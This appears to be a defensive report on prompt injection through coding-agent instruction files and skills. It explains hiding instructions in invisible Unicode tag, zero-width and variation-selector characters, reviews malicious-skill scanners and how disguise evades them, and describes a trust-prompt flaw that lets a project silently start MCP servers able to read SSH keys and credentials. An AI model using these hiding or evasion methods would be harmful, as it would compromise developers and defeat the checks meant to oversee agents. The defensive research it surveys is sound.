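Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The code point of the letter H is U+0048, where 0048 is a hexadecimal (base 16) number. Files store code points as bytes, usually in an encoding called UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters.

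Rendering is the later step that turns code points into shapes on the screen. Some characters have no shape of their own because they only affect their neighbours, for example by joining two emoji into one or setting the direction of Arabic text. When a program can't display an ordinary letter, it should draw a box to show that something is missing. But when a program doesn't support a joiner, the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, recommends drawing nothing. It publishes a list of these "default ignorable" characters. The rule keeps text tidy on older devices, but it also lets an attacker predict which characters almost every program will not display.

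A coding agent normally passes an instruction file to its model without rendering it. A program called a tokenizer divides the stored text into tokens, the short pieces that the model processes. Invisible characters produce tokens just as visible ones do, unless the agent removes them first. The model may or may not obey instructions written in those characters.

Four classes of character account for most of the known methods:

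| Class | Code points | Legitimate uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0000–U+E007F | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B–U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | Joined emoji, Persian and Indic spelling, control of line breaks, a marker at the start of a file |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choosing between forms of a character, such as a colour or a plain emoji |
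| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with left-to-right text |

Tag characters are the most convenient for hiding English, because they include an invisible copy of every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. The Unicode Consortium created them to label the language of a passage, dropped that use because it was complicated and unnecessary, and later reused them for flags.

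The two main ranges of variation selectors together contain 256 characters, one for each possible value of a byte, so they can encode any computer file. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, the GlassWorm malware used runs of these invisible characters in a real attack to hide program code in VS Code extensions. It did not use them to hide instructions to an agent.

Bidirectional controls, which Trojan Source used, usually rearrange visible text instead of adding a hidden message.

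### A hidden "Hi"

Each English letter has an invisible counterpart among the tag characters, with a code point E0000 (hexadecimal) higher. The counterpart of H (U+0048) is U+E0048, and that of i (U+0069) is U+E0069. In UTF-8, the hidden word "Hi" takes eight bytes: F3 A0 81 88 F3 A0 81 A9.

A person who opens the file in an ordinary viewer sees nothing there. A scanner decodes the first four bytes as U+E0048, which is in the tag range. Subtracting E0000 leaves 48, the code for H, and the next four bytes give i in the same way. The scanner can then report the line and column of two tag characters that spell "Hi".

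*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five language models on text hidden with tag characters and with a binary code made from two zero-width characters. The code uses the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1, with eight digits per letter. H is 01001000 and i is 01101001, so "Hi" takes 16 invisible characters, or 48 bytes. To decode it, a scanner has to work out which character stands for which digit and how many digits make a letter. It can try the obvious arrangements almost instantly, but an attacker can invent others.

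A scanner can raise an alarm without decoding anything, because there is no reason for English text to contain 16 zero-width characters in a row. Some attacks may contain no message to decode. Graves cites work by Gao and colleagues, who used variation selectors to change how a request splits into tokens and so get past a model's safety training. A scanner that reported only readable messages would miss such an attack.

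Karliner's own article on the Rules File Backdoor contains a longer example. A title in its reference list includes about 60 tag characters, which spell out a request for some emoji and a joke about getting hacked. The title belongs to a page about hiding text this way, so someone may have copied the hidden text along with the title. Readers of the article see only the visible title. A developer who copies rules from a website can also pick up hidden text without seeing it.

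People do have indirect clues. A 500-letter instruction written in tag characters adds 2,000 bytes to a file, and the cursor may seem to stick as it moves through them. But few readers would compare a file's size with the amount of text on the screen.

### How a scanner works through a file

A scanner of this kind needs no AI. It works in five steps:

1. **Decode the file.** The scanner reads the stored bytes as UTF-8 and reports any that are invalid. It has to use the file itself, because text that someone copied from a formatted page may have lost characters on the way. If the instruction file imports other files, the scanner must open those too.
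2. **Classify each code point.** The scanner compares every number with Unicode's list of default ignorable characters, which covers all four classes. The list also includes code points that Unicode has reserved but not yet assigned, among them most of the range from U+E0000 to U+E0FFF. Programs should leave these off the screen as well, so a scanner that looked only for characters with names would miss a message written in them.
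3. **Allow legitimate sequences.** The scanner passes over invisible characters that have a proper function where they stand, such as a joiner inside an emoji.
4. **Report the position and the decoded content.** For each remaining character or run, the scanner gives the line, the column, the code points and, if it can, the hidden text.
5. **Block, strip or ask.** The scanner refuses the file, removes the characters or leaves the decision to a person.

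The third step causes most of the difficulty. The right choice in the fifth depends on who is running the scanner. A registry can block a file and invite the author to upload a clean copy. A coding agent can strip the characters and continue, but it should tell the user, since a hidden instruction suggests the rest of the file is suspect too. Asking the user is useful only if the question includes the decoded text.

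Decoding also creates a smaller risk. An AI reviewer that later reads the scanner's report could follow the decoded instruction. The report should at least label the instruction as suspect.

### Invisible characters in honest files

Emoji are the most likely source of false alarms in an English instruction file. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop. The yellow warning sign, which people often put beside important rules, is a plain triangle followed by a variation selector that makes it display in colour. A scanner that flagged every joiner and selector would flag both emoji.

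The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are the only emoji in common use that need tag characters. The English flag, for example, is a black flag followed by the tag versions of the letters "gbeng" and a closing tag. A scanner should allow only these three exact sequences. If it allowed any tag characters that follow a black flag, an attacker could hide a message by putting a black flag in front of it.

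In some languages, zero-width characters are part of the spelling. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives the example of the Persian word for "update", roughly *be-ruz*, which contains a zero-width non-joiner. Without it, the word becomes the man's name Behrooz, so an agent that stripped all such characters from a Persian instruction file would change what the file says. Another of the paper's examples is the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka, which contains a zero-width joiner. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would damage emoji and Indic text, and recommends filters that look for the patterns used in hidden messages instead.

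Invisible characters that get into a file by accident also cause false alarms. Some programs put the character U+FEFF at the start of a file to identify its encoding. The Unicode Consortium notes that joining several files can leave this marker in the middle of the combined file. This could easily happen when a developer assembles one rules file from several templates.

Hidden text can also be deliberate and harmless. Freytag, Davis and Scherer report that outside groups have proposed using variation selectors to attach invisible metadata to plain text (*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, 2026). If such labels became common, a scanner would find them in harmless files. Freytag and colleagues propose making long runs of selectors a violation of the Unicode standard, whatever their purpose. A scanner could then correctly flag the labels as violations.

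Nobody has published a false-positive rate for character checks on instruction files. GitHub's Trojan Source search produced many false positives, but these came from text-direction control characters in program code. The rate for tag characters should be far lower, since their only common legitimate use is in three flag emoji.

### Banning the characters or allowing them in context

A project can avoid most of these judgements by banning invisible characters from its instruction files. The rule takes a few lines of code, and contributors can understand it immediately. An English-speaking team would lose some emoji, but Persian needs invisible characters for correct spelling, so a Persian-speaking team would probably turn the check off.

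In Unicode's guidance for program code, Leroy and Davis advise toolmakers not to prohibit bidirectional controls, because these help to display text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts correctly. They also show that a ban would not prevent all misleading code. In one example, a line with two Hebrew letters and no control characters appears to run forwards through the alphabet, but it actually runs backwards and does nothing. They recommend that editors display code according to its structure, and that tools remove stray controls and insert correct ones. A project worried about deception can require every contribution to pass through such a tool.

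This guidance does not fully apply to instruction files. An editor can use a programming language's grammar to separate comments from commands, but an AGENTS.md file is mostly prose. A model may also act on a sentence anywhere in the file, whereas a compiler ignores comments. Both differences favour stricter rules for instruction files than for code, at least for characters that the file's language does not need.

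In March 2026, Freytag and colleagues proposed tests for when an invisible character is "misplaced". For example, a tag character is misplaced outside a valid flag sequence, and a variation selector is misplaced if it does not directly follow a suitable character. Except for tags, two identical invisible characters in a row are almost always misplaced. They want programs to draw a missing-character box in these cases, citing prompt injection as one reason.

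Unicode 18.0 adopted at least part of this approach. The Unicode Consortium (2026) said on 16 September, in *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0*, that the new version recommends making improper variation selectors visible because research has shown that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications. As editors and browsers follow the recommendation, people will be able to see some text that is now invisible. This will take time and won't help with files that nobody opens.

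The March proposal leaves gaps that a scanner should close. It doesn't count a single variation selector after an ordinary letter as misplaced, even if Unicode has assigned the pair no meaning, because a later version might assign one. An attacker could therefore hide a message by putting one selector after each visible letter. A scanner can be stricter than a display program and accept only the pairs on Unicode's current lists. The proposal also has no specific rule against a zero-width joiner between two English letters, where it has no effect. Leroy and Davis recommend warning about such joiners in the names programmers give to parts of their code, and a scanner could apply the same test to prose.

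A reasonable policy for instruction files would combine the two approaches. It would ban unassigned code points and all tag characters outside the three flags, since hardly anyone needs them. It would accept variation selectors only in listed pairs, and joiners only in emoji and in scripts that use them. A team that writes only in English could accept joiners only in emoji.

### Where the check can run

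The editor is the earliest place to catch hidden text. GitHub's warnings refer readers to VS Code, which GitHub says highlights hidden characters by default. Leroy and Davis say that VS Code also outlines any character that has a variation selector, so even a thinly spread message would leave visible marks. But VS Code can use different defaults for different file types, and GitHub does not say whether its statement covers Markdown, the format of most instruction files. A team that relies on the highlighting should test it by pasting a harmless hidden word into an AGENTS.md file and checking whether VS Code highlights it.

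Developers can also switch off the highlighting, which in VS Code marks visible letters that resemble English ones as well as invisible characters. Leroy and Davis call marking individual lookalike letters "ill-advised", because people who write in other alphabets would see so many marks that they would disable the feature. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Why some characters are marked out?*, a developer working on a game's translation file asked about the strange marks, and the reply recommended turning off the setting for ambiguous characters.

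That setting leaves the marking of invisible characters on. However, *vscode settings.json* (liusixun2025, 2026), a ready-made settings file posted on a programming site, turns off both. One post does not show how common this is, but anyone who copies the file loses the protection without having decided to.

The *VS Code Gremlins* extension highlights invisible characters and puts an icon in the margin beside each affected line. It can also add them to the editor's list of problems. It detects only the characters on its own list, which users can change.

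Pillar Security's free scanner runs on a web page. Karliner shows that it reveals the hidden instructions in the poisoned Cursor rule, but doesn't specify which types of characters it detects. It is useful for checking a single suspicious file, but someone has to remember to use it.

Automatic checks run without anyone having to remember them. A pre-commit check is a small program that Git runs on a developer's machine before it saves a change. It can catch hidden text that the developer has just pasted from a website, but each developer has to install it and anyone can skip it. A check on the build server, which tests proposed changes, applies to all contributors. If the project makes it compulsory, nobody can merge a pull request that fails. An attacker who can write directly to an unprotected branch avoids the server check, as Miasma did.

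A check by the agent when it loads a file has the widest reach, because it applies however the file arrived. It also examines the version the model is about to receive, including any changes since the last review. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes using code to protect AI applications from hidden tag characters. Graves considers filtering at the tokenizer the most robust defence, because the model would never receive the hidden characters.

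| Where the check runs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Hidden text in any file that a person opens | Files nobody opens; users who have turned highlighting off |
| Pre-commit check | Text that a developer has just added | Files from elsewhere; developers who skip the check |
| Build server | Every pull request, if the check is compulsory | Direct changes to unprotected branches; files outside the project |
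| Code host | Files on the host's website | Files that arrive by another route |
| Agent at load time | Every file the agent loads | Text that reaches the model through a tool the filter does not cover |

Only a tool vendor can build the last check into its product for all users. The other checks are still useful because they can stop a poisoned file from spreading to people whose agents have no filter.

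### A lookalike letter in curl

Character checks can also find some visible text, such as a letter swapped for a lookalike from another alphabet. In 2025 James Fuller, a contributor to the widely used data transfer program curl, submitted a large cleanup of the project's scripts in which he had made one such swap in a web address, as a lesson to the team. None of the project's reviewers or automatic tests caught it.

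Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reproduced the trick by replacing a Latin g with the Armenian letter co. GitHub's comparison page marked the line as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical. An attacker could make the change less suspicious by including a real correction on the same line. GitHub's new warning about hidden text did not help, because the Armenian letter is visible. Gitea, a rival code-hosting program, did warn about a similar change.

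Stenberg's team added a check to its build server. It examines every file in the repository and rejects any character outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, unless the character or file is on a short list of exceptions. The team first had to clean up its test files, some of which contained such characters by mistake. On the day Stenberg publicised the problem, GitHub told him it was working on a fix.

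The same substitution in an instruction file could change the visible address from which an agent is told to download a program, though a lookalike letter can't carry a hidden sentence. Curl's rule would catch the lookalike letter and all four classes of invisible character. An English-speaking team could adopt the rule for its instruction files if it gave up emoji and typographic quotation marks.

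A registry that accepts instructions in Russian or Chinese could not use this rule. It could instead look for words that mix alphabets, such as an English word with one Armenian letter, but Leroy and Davis describe the limits of this method. Russian programmers legitimately write names that begin with "HTTP" and continue in Cyrillic, and an attacker can write some English-looking words entirely in Cyrillic letters, which the check would miss. Leroy and Davis recommend comparing names with one another and warning when two different names look alike. That works well in a program, where the genuine name usually appears somewhere else. A web address in an instruction file may appear only once, so the scanner would need a list of genuine addresses to compare it with.

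Even curl's strict rule allows some lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium points out that "MICROS0FT", spelled with a zero, deceives people without any foreign letter. A scanner can search for known examples, but it cannot list every misspelling of every package and website.

### Visible text that people miss

Other methods exploit the way people view a file. An HTML comment is visible in the raw text but disappears when a website formats the page. Software can find every HTML comment by its opening and closing marks, but it can't tell from the marks which comments are hostile, because authors also use them for honest notes to other maintainers. Removing comments before the text reaches the model, as Claude Code does for most comments in CLAUDE.md, makes it unnecessary to tell them apart.

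People can see an encoded string but can't read it. In Base64, a common way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits, "Hi" becomes "SGk=". A scanner can decode long Base64 strings and examine the result, but projects also use Base64 legitimately for images and keys. A scanner can't try every possible code, because an attacker can choose a less familiar one or invent one and explain it to the model in the same file.

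An attacker can also push a sentence off the screen with hundreds of spaces or blank lines, or bury it deep in a very long file. Spaces are not default ignorable characters, so a scanner for invisible text would miss them. A separate check for long gaps and very long lines catches crude padding, but not an instruction on line 900 of a long style guide.

Software that has the raw file and an up-to-date character list can find tag characters, unassigned invisible code points and misused variation selectors with near certainty and few false alarms. It can also find every zero-width character and bidirectional control, but these can be legitimate in files that use Persian, Arabic or Indic scripts, so it sometimes has to assess whether they belong there. It finds lookalike letters reliably only where a project can restrict its files to one alphabet. It can locate comments and large gaps, but finding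 them doesn't show whether they are malicious. Invented codes and hostile sentences in ordinary prose contain no distinctive characters, so to detect them a scanner has to assess what the words would make an agent do.

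## Can scanners recognise malicious instructions written in plain words?

Companies routinely use AGENTS.md to tell agents to send all network traffic through a named proxy, an intermediary server. Etteib and colleagues found the same kind of instruction in a marketplace skill that claimed to analyse shares. The attacker controlled that proxy and could read the agent's requests and alter the replies. A scanner that checks only the wording can't tell the two instructions apart, because they differ in who runs the server and whether the task needs it.

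*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scanner has to judge whether each step fits the task the skill advertises, because harmless skills also ask for access tokens and give the agent a role to play.

People also disagree about which skills are malicious. Two reviewers with security experience examined 359 marketplace skills that Etteib and colleagues' software had flagged, and 121 remained in dispute. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections of skills and found 34 skills that one collection labelled malicious and another harmless.

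### Five ways to scan a file

The simplest scanners compare a file with a list of suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Patterns work well on previously reported malware, but ordinary development work also matches many of them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested a large public set of pattern rules on 140 skills. The harmless skills triggered an average of 106 alerts each, and the malicious ones triggered 60.

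**Code analysis.** Other scanners work out what a skill's commands and scripts can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, which extracts the commands, web addresses and environment variables from a skill, infers what access they need and compares that with the access the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that a skill which passes cannot exceed its declared access, but the proof covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts, not prose that persuades an agent to do something else. SkillFortify also looks for signs that a skill encodes data and sends it to an untrusted address. In Bhardwaj's own test, this check caught no malicious skill that simple patterns had missed.

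A **language model used as a judge** can read the instructions and scripts together and assess whether they serve the stated purpose, which is much closer to asking whether they are malicious. The verdict depends on the choice of model and the prompt, and an attacker can try to influence it because the model has to read the hostile text.

A language model's attention determines how strongly each piece of text affects its output. Etteib and colleagues reasoned that an injected instruction can work only if it attracts attention. Their pipeline, Locate-and-Judge, splits a skill into paragraphs, list items and code blocks, and uses a small model to measure how much attention each one draws. A larger model then judges only the five that draw the most.

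The gain in accuracy is uncertain. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the judge caught 10 when it examined every passage and 11 when it examined only the five top-ranked passages. A simple keyword count put the injected passage in the top five just as often as attention did. Locate-and-Judge did better on real marketplaces, where it caught 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, against 81 for the same judge reading whole files. But the 131 include only skills that at least one of these two methods had flagged, so both figures overstate recall, the share of malicious files that a scanner flags. The pipeline also cut the judge's estimated bill for about 135,000 skills from $76 to $34, but this saving matters little to a registry that can afford either amount.

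Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent work through each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. The agent refused dangerous steps and recorded the actions the skill called for, while monitoring software logged files, programs and network traffic. Other language models then assessed the evidence.

In a test on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, the system caught 68% of the malicious ones from their text alone and wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless ones. With the sandbox records of what each skill tried to do, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged five. Adding pattern matches to the sandbox records raised the share caught to 85%, but adding them to the text alone cut it to 35%. The sandbox records were therefore the most useful evidence. A sandbox can still miss an attack that waits for a particular date, user or file, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an uneventful run does not prove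 a skill harmless.

### Twelve configurations on the same skills

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ready-made skill scanners, testing 12 configurations on the same 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model with its refusals removed wrote the other 3,214. The researchers kept a generated skill only if an agent in a sandbox carried out the intended attack, or recognised the injected instruction and refused it. The harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

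The table shows six of the configurations. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that the scanner flagged.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Fixed rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | Fixed rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
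| Cisco Skill Scanner, without language model | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The three configurations that used a language model caught most attacks, but they also flagged between a sixth and a third of popular, harmless skills. VirusTotal hardly ever raised a false alarm, but the test probably understates its false alarm rate because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

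Most of the tools had more trouble with attacks made only of words. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99% on malicious code to 75% on malicious instructions, and the recall of Cisco's rules fell from 47% to 19%. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks, but in the detailed results Sentry's full mode still caught 97.6% of them. Sentry's weakness in this test was false alarms.

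On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rose to 88%. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most used the same trick of demanding a fake helper program. VirusTotal caught nearly all the skills that delivered malware this way, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials by other means. The 88% figure is therefore a fair guide to how well VirusTotal would detect a repeat of the same campaign, but a poor guide to its performance on new attacks.

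Combining tools did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for malicious software packages with detectors of prompt injection. When they counted an alarm from either tool, several pairs caught nearly all attacks but also flagged most harmless skills. When they required both tools to agree, false alarms fell but most pairs missed too many attacks. Attention Tracker, an older attention-based detector, flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. It was designed for text that should contain no instructions, but skills consist almost entirely of instructions.

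### Unfamiliar files raise more false alarms

A benchmark can make a scanner look better than it is if the test files resemble those used to build it. Wang and colleagues measured this with 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 were malicious. They trained simple classifiers to detect words or letter sequences typical of malicious skills. On a random sample from the collections used for training, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills. On three collections left out of training, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. It had evidently learned the style of the harmless skills in its training data and flagged those written differently.

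Bhardwaj reports that SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. But a program generated the harmless skills to contain no malicious patterns. Real harmless skills often start other programs and contact servers, which could trigger false alarms, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that skills from real installations would be "the sterner test". He calculates that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.4%, but that figure accounts only for chance variation among skills generated in the same way.

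When Wang and colleagues ran SkillFortify on the three unseen collections, it caught 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of harmless ones. All 272 false alarms were among the 455 harmless skills from an outside collection, and none were among the 90 from SkillFortify's own benchmark.

Results for a single product therefore vary widely between studies. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, had a recall of 91% in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, 36% in Guo and colleagues', 15% in Etteib and colleagues' and 2.5% in Wang and colleagues'. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, which also produced a false-positive rate of 55%. Wang and colleagues counted only serious alerts and gave the scanner the main instruction text without the scripts. The false-positive rate in their test was 1.1%. Anyone who quotes a scanner's recall should also give its false-positive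 rate, the alert threshold and the kind of files scanned.

The test by Truong-Le and colleagues is too small to show how often their system raises false alarms. It wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless skills, or 8%, but by the usual statistical estimate the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. The test skills also came from the same sources as the skills used to develop the system, so the rate could be higher on skills from other sources. Their benchmark and the one used by Wang and colleagues are not independent, because MalSkillBench supplied 300 of Truong-Le and colleagues' 700 skills and was the largest source of malicious skills for Wang and colleagues.

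The judges in these comparisons were mostly small, cheap models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones may do better. But a better model still can't read facts that aren't in the file, such as who owns a proxy. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, to decide whether scanner warnings about agent configuration pointed to real defects. In 157 cases that depended on context, the model agreed with a human reviewer 71% of the time, only a little more often than chance. The reviewer was one of the researchers, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the reviewer was right when they disagreed.

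### From skills to rules files and settings files

None of these benchmarks tested scanners on ordinary AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or Cursor rules files. Their percentages don't apply to these files, but the general difficulty does, because the files also consist of instructions that an agent is meant to follow.

Malicious instructions may be harder to detect in rules files than in skills. A skill has a stated purpose, so a judge can question why a calendar skill needs a password. A rules file applies to everything the agent does in a project and has no single purpose to check its instructions against. Rules files also usually come without scripts, so the lower detection rates for attacks written in words are more relevant to them. In MalSkillBench, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught only about a third of the attacks that inserted false or biased content into the agent's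 output. The Rules File Backdoor, which added a script to a web page, is roughly this kind of attack, although Pillar also hid its text using characters that software can detect.

On the other hand, rules files may cause fewer false alarms. The Cursor rules that Jiang and Nam studied consisted mostly of coding conventions and project descriptions, which look less suspicious than a skill that installs software. A scanner that can read the whole repository could also check whether a command in the rules matches the project's build process. Finding out which effect is stronger would require testing a scanner on a large, representative set of rules files.

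A scanner can establish some facts about settings files with near certainty. Kapner and colleagues scanned 3,171 public repositories that contained agent configuration. Of the 1,063 projects with settings for MCP servers (excluding repositories that were mainly collections of skills), 24.5% named a package without fixing its version, so a later installation could fetch different code. This is worth correcting, but a scanner that treated it as a sign of attack would flag about a quarter of such projects. SkillFortify caught a smaller share of malicious MCP settings (84%) than of malicious skills (97%), because a settings file may contain only one command and no explanation.

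Even factual checks can be wrong, and a second scanner adds little assurance if it rests on the same misunderstanding of the agent. Kapner and colleagues' scanner reported that certain permissions for a file-search command would let an agent run any program. A second program, which the team wrote to verify the scanner, gave the same result. Claude Code's documentation showed that both results were wrong, because the agent does not automatically approve that use of the command. Correcting the error removed 62 findings.

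### Most alarms would be false

Malicious files are rare, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, which is close to the share that Etteib and colleagues confirmed in the marketplaces, and that a scanner flags 95% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 files, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious files and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the 5,090 flagged files would be malicious.

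If *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged files that are malicious is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The next table applies this formula to the rates from MalSkillBench, again for 100,000 files of which 100 are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of flagged files that are malicious | Malicious files missed |
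|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98 | 23,402 | 0.4% | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 15,485 | 0.6% | 13 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 2,048 | 1.4% | 71 |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 100 | 18% | 78 |

At this rate, a developer who adds ten files a year would come across a malicious one about once a century. Sentry's scanner would raise two or three false alarms every year, and most people would soon stop reading them. A flag is a reason to look at a passage, so it is useful only if the scanner shows which one.

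Scanning is most informative for files that already look doubtful, because a flagged file is then more likely to be malicious. If a developer has reason to think that 1 in 10 files of a certain kind is malicious, perhaps because strangers send them with job offers, the scanner with 95% recall and 5% false alarms would be correct for about 68% of the files it flagged.

For a tool vendor, the same percentages apply to far more files. If its agents loaded ten million new files a year, a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag almost 500,000 of them. The vendor could reasonably block files that match known malware, but it would need much lower error rates before blocking files because a language model flagged them as suspicious.

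Registries are better placed, because they can have people review the alarms before any user sees them. Guo and colleagues cite a report that daily submissions to the major skill platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. At 500 a day, a scanner with Sentry's false-alarm rate would flag about 117 harmless skills daily, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly ten hours. A registry can reduce this work by flagging only the clearest cases, as Etteib and colleagues did. That left them 359 flags to review from about 135,000 skills, but in laboratory tests their pipeline had caught only about half of the malicious skills at that threshold.

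Their review also shows how much the reported accuracy depends on what counts as an error. They give a precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) of 83%, based on 131 malicious skills and 27 false alarms. This excludes 121 disputed skills and 80 security-testing tools. Confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359 flagged skills. Several of the false alarms were skills that warned users about malware.

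### Evasion and harmful parts that arrive later

The measured recall applies to attackers who have not adapted to the scanner. Many scanners are public, so an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what they did. More than 90% of those disguised with the most effective method got past each scanner tested.

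Ji and colleagues' own detector runs skills in a sandbox and follows sensitive data through the system. It caught 97% of the attacks in one benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 2%, and 87% of a set of real malicious skills. Disguising an attack made little difference, because it still had to do something harmful when it ran. Other researchers have not yet attacked this detector as persistently as Ji and colleagues attacked the static ones.

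A file that looks harmless to a scanner can also become dangerous when an agent uses it. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to set up a project whose files contained no malicious code. During setup, the project fetched its harmful part from elsewhere, which gave the attacker control of the developer's account on the machine. The attacker could replace that part at any time without changing the project.

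Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner would ever catch the attack, but they do not report testing any. A scanner could have warned that the project runs material from outside. Many legitimate installers do the same, so the warning would not have shown whether the project was malicious. A sandbox with network access might have recorded the attack, but only if the harmful part was available during the test.

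### What a clean scan justifies

A clean result from a scanner with low recall gives almost no reassurance. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, VirusTotal's results in MalSkillBench imply that about 1 in 1,270 of the files it passes is still malicious. For Sentry's full mode the figure is about 1 in 47,000, but that mode also flags almost a quarter of harmless files. Neither figure holds if the attacker tested the file against the scanner first.

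A clean scan shows only that this version of the scanner detected nothing malicious in this version of the file. That result can help a registry stop known malware from spreading again, or help a developer choose which of several unfamiliar files to read first. It does not justify giving a stranger's file access to passwords or letting an agent follow it unsupervised, and it doesn't cover the next version of the file or anything the file later fetches.

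## Do trust prompts and warnings let users decide knowingly?

Because a file can pass a scan and still be unsafe, coding agents leave the decision to the user through a trust prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI treat accepting the prompt as consent to whatever the project's settings then start, which is fair only if the user knew what they were accepting.

Users can decide knowingly only if the prompt appears before anything happens and tells them what will happen. If they refuse, they must still have some way to get on with their work. The prompt also has to be rare enough that people still read it. In 2011, three Microsoft engineers, Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, set a similar standard called NEAT, which says a security warning should be necessary, explained, actionable and tested. By "necessary" they meant that software should not prompt the user when it can make a safe choice itself.

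### What one keypress could start

Adversa AI's TrustFall report of 7 May 2026 describes a project with two small settings files, one defining an MCP server and the other approving it in advance. When a developer opened the project in Claude Code and pressed Enter at the trust prompt, a normal session began and the server started in the background, with nothing on the screen to show it. The server could read the developer's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, shell history and other projects' source code, and could keep a connection to the attacker open.

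A project's settings file could also approve particular tools in advance. Nothing ran until the model called one of those tools, but the user saw no further prompt at that point either.

The prompt read, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It added that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Adversa AI objects that an MCP server can reach far beyond the folder. The prompt did mention execution, but a developer could easily think this meant the agent might run something later, when asked, and not realize that a program chosen by the project's author would start at once.

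Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that .mcp.json could execute code and offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder but keep its MCP servers off, or refuse. The newer prompt has neither the warning nor the middle choice. People may be more likely to read a shorter prompt, and a developer who had never used an MCP server may have understood little of the old warning. Losing the middle choice matters more, because it let a developer work on a stranger's project without starting its servers or having to inspect them first.

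After Anthropic declined the report, Adversa AI tried the same attack on three other command-line agents. All four started the project's servers as soon as the user accepted. The table shows their prompts in May 2026.

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists each server | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
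| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Adversa AI says that Claude Code's users are not making an informed decision, and that this is "not a close question". It based this view on comparing the prompt's wording with its effects, and did not ask any users what they thought they had agreed to. The comparison is fairly convincing for Claude Code and Copilot CLI, because neither prompt mentions the servers that are about to start. Users who read Gemini CLI's prompt would have known which servers these were, but not whether they were safe.

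Anthropic has since restricted some of what Claude Code accepts before the user answers the trust prompt. Until version 2.1.207, Claude Code accepted server approvals from a local settings file that Git did not track, even in a folder the user had never trusted. Anthropic's November documentation states that a cloned repository "can't approve its own servers", but applies this to folders the user has not trusted. Read literally, this means a project's own approval still counts after the user accepts the prompt, which is the sequence Adversa AI reported.

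According to Google's documentation, Gemini CLI's trust prompt lists the project's custom commands, hooks and skills as well as its MCP servers, which is more than Adversa AI's comparison covers. It was the most informative of the four prompts, but Google has since retired the product. Cursor has corrected a message that appeared briefly when someone quit from its trust prompt, but the fix doesn't give users any more information about the project.

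### Code that ran before the user answered

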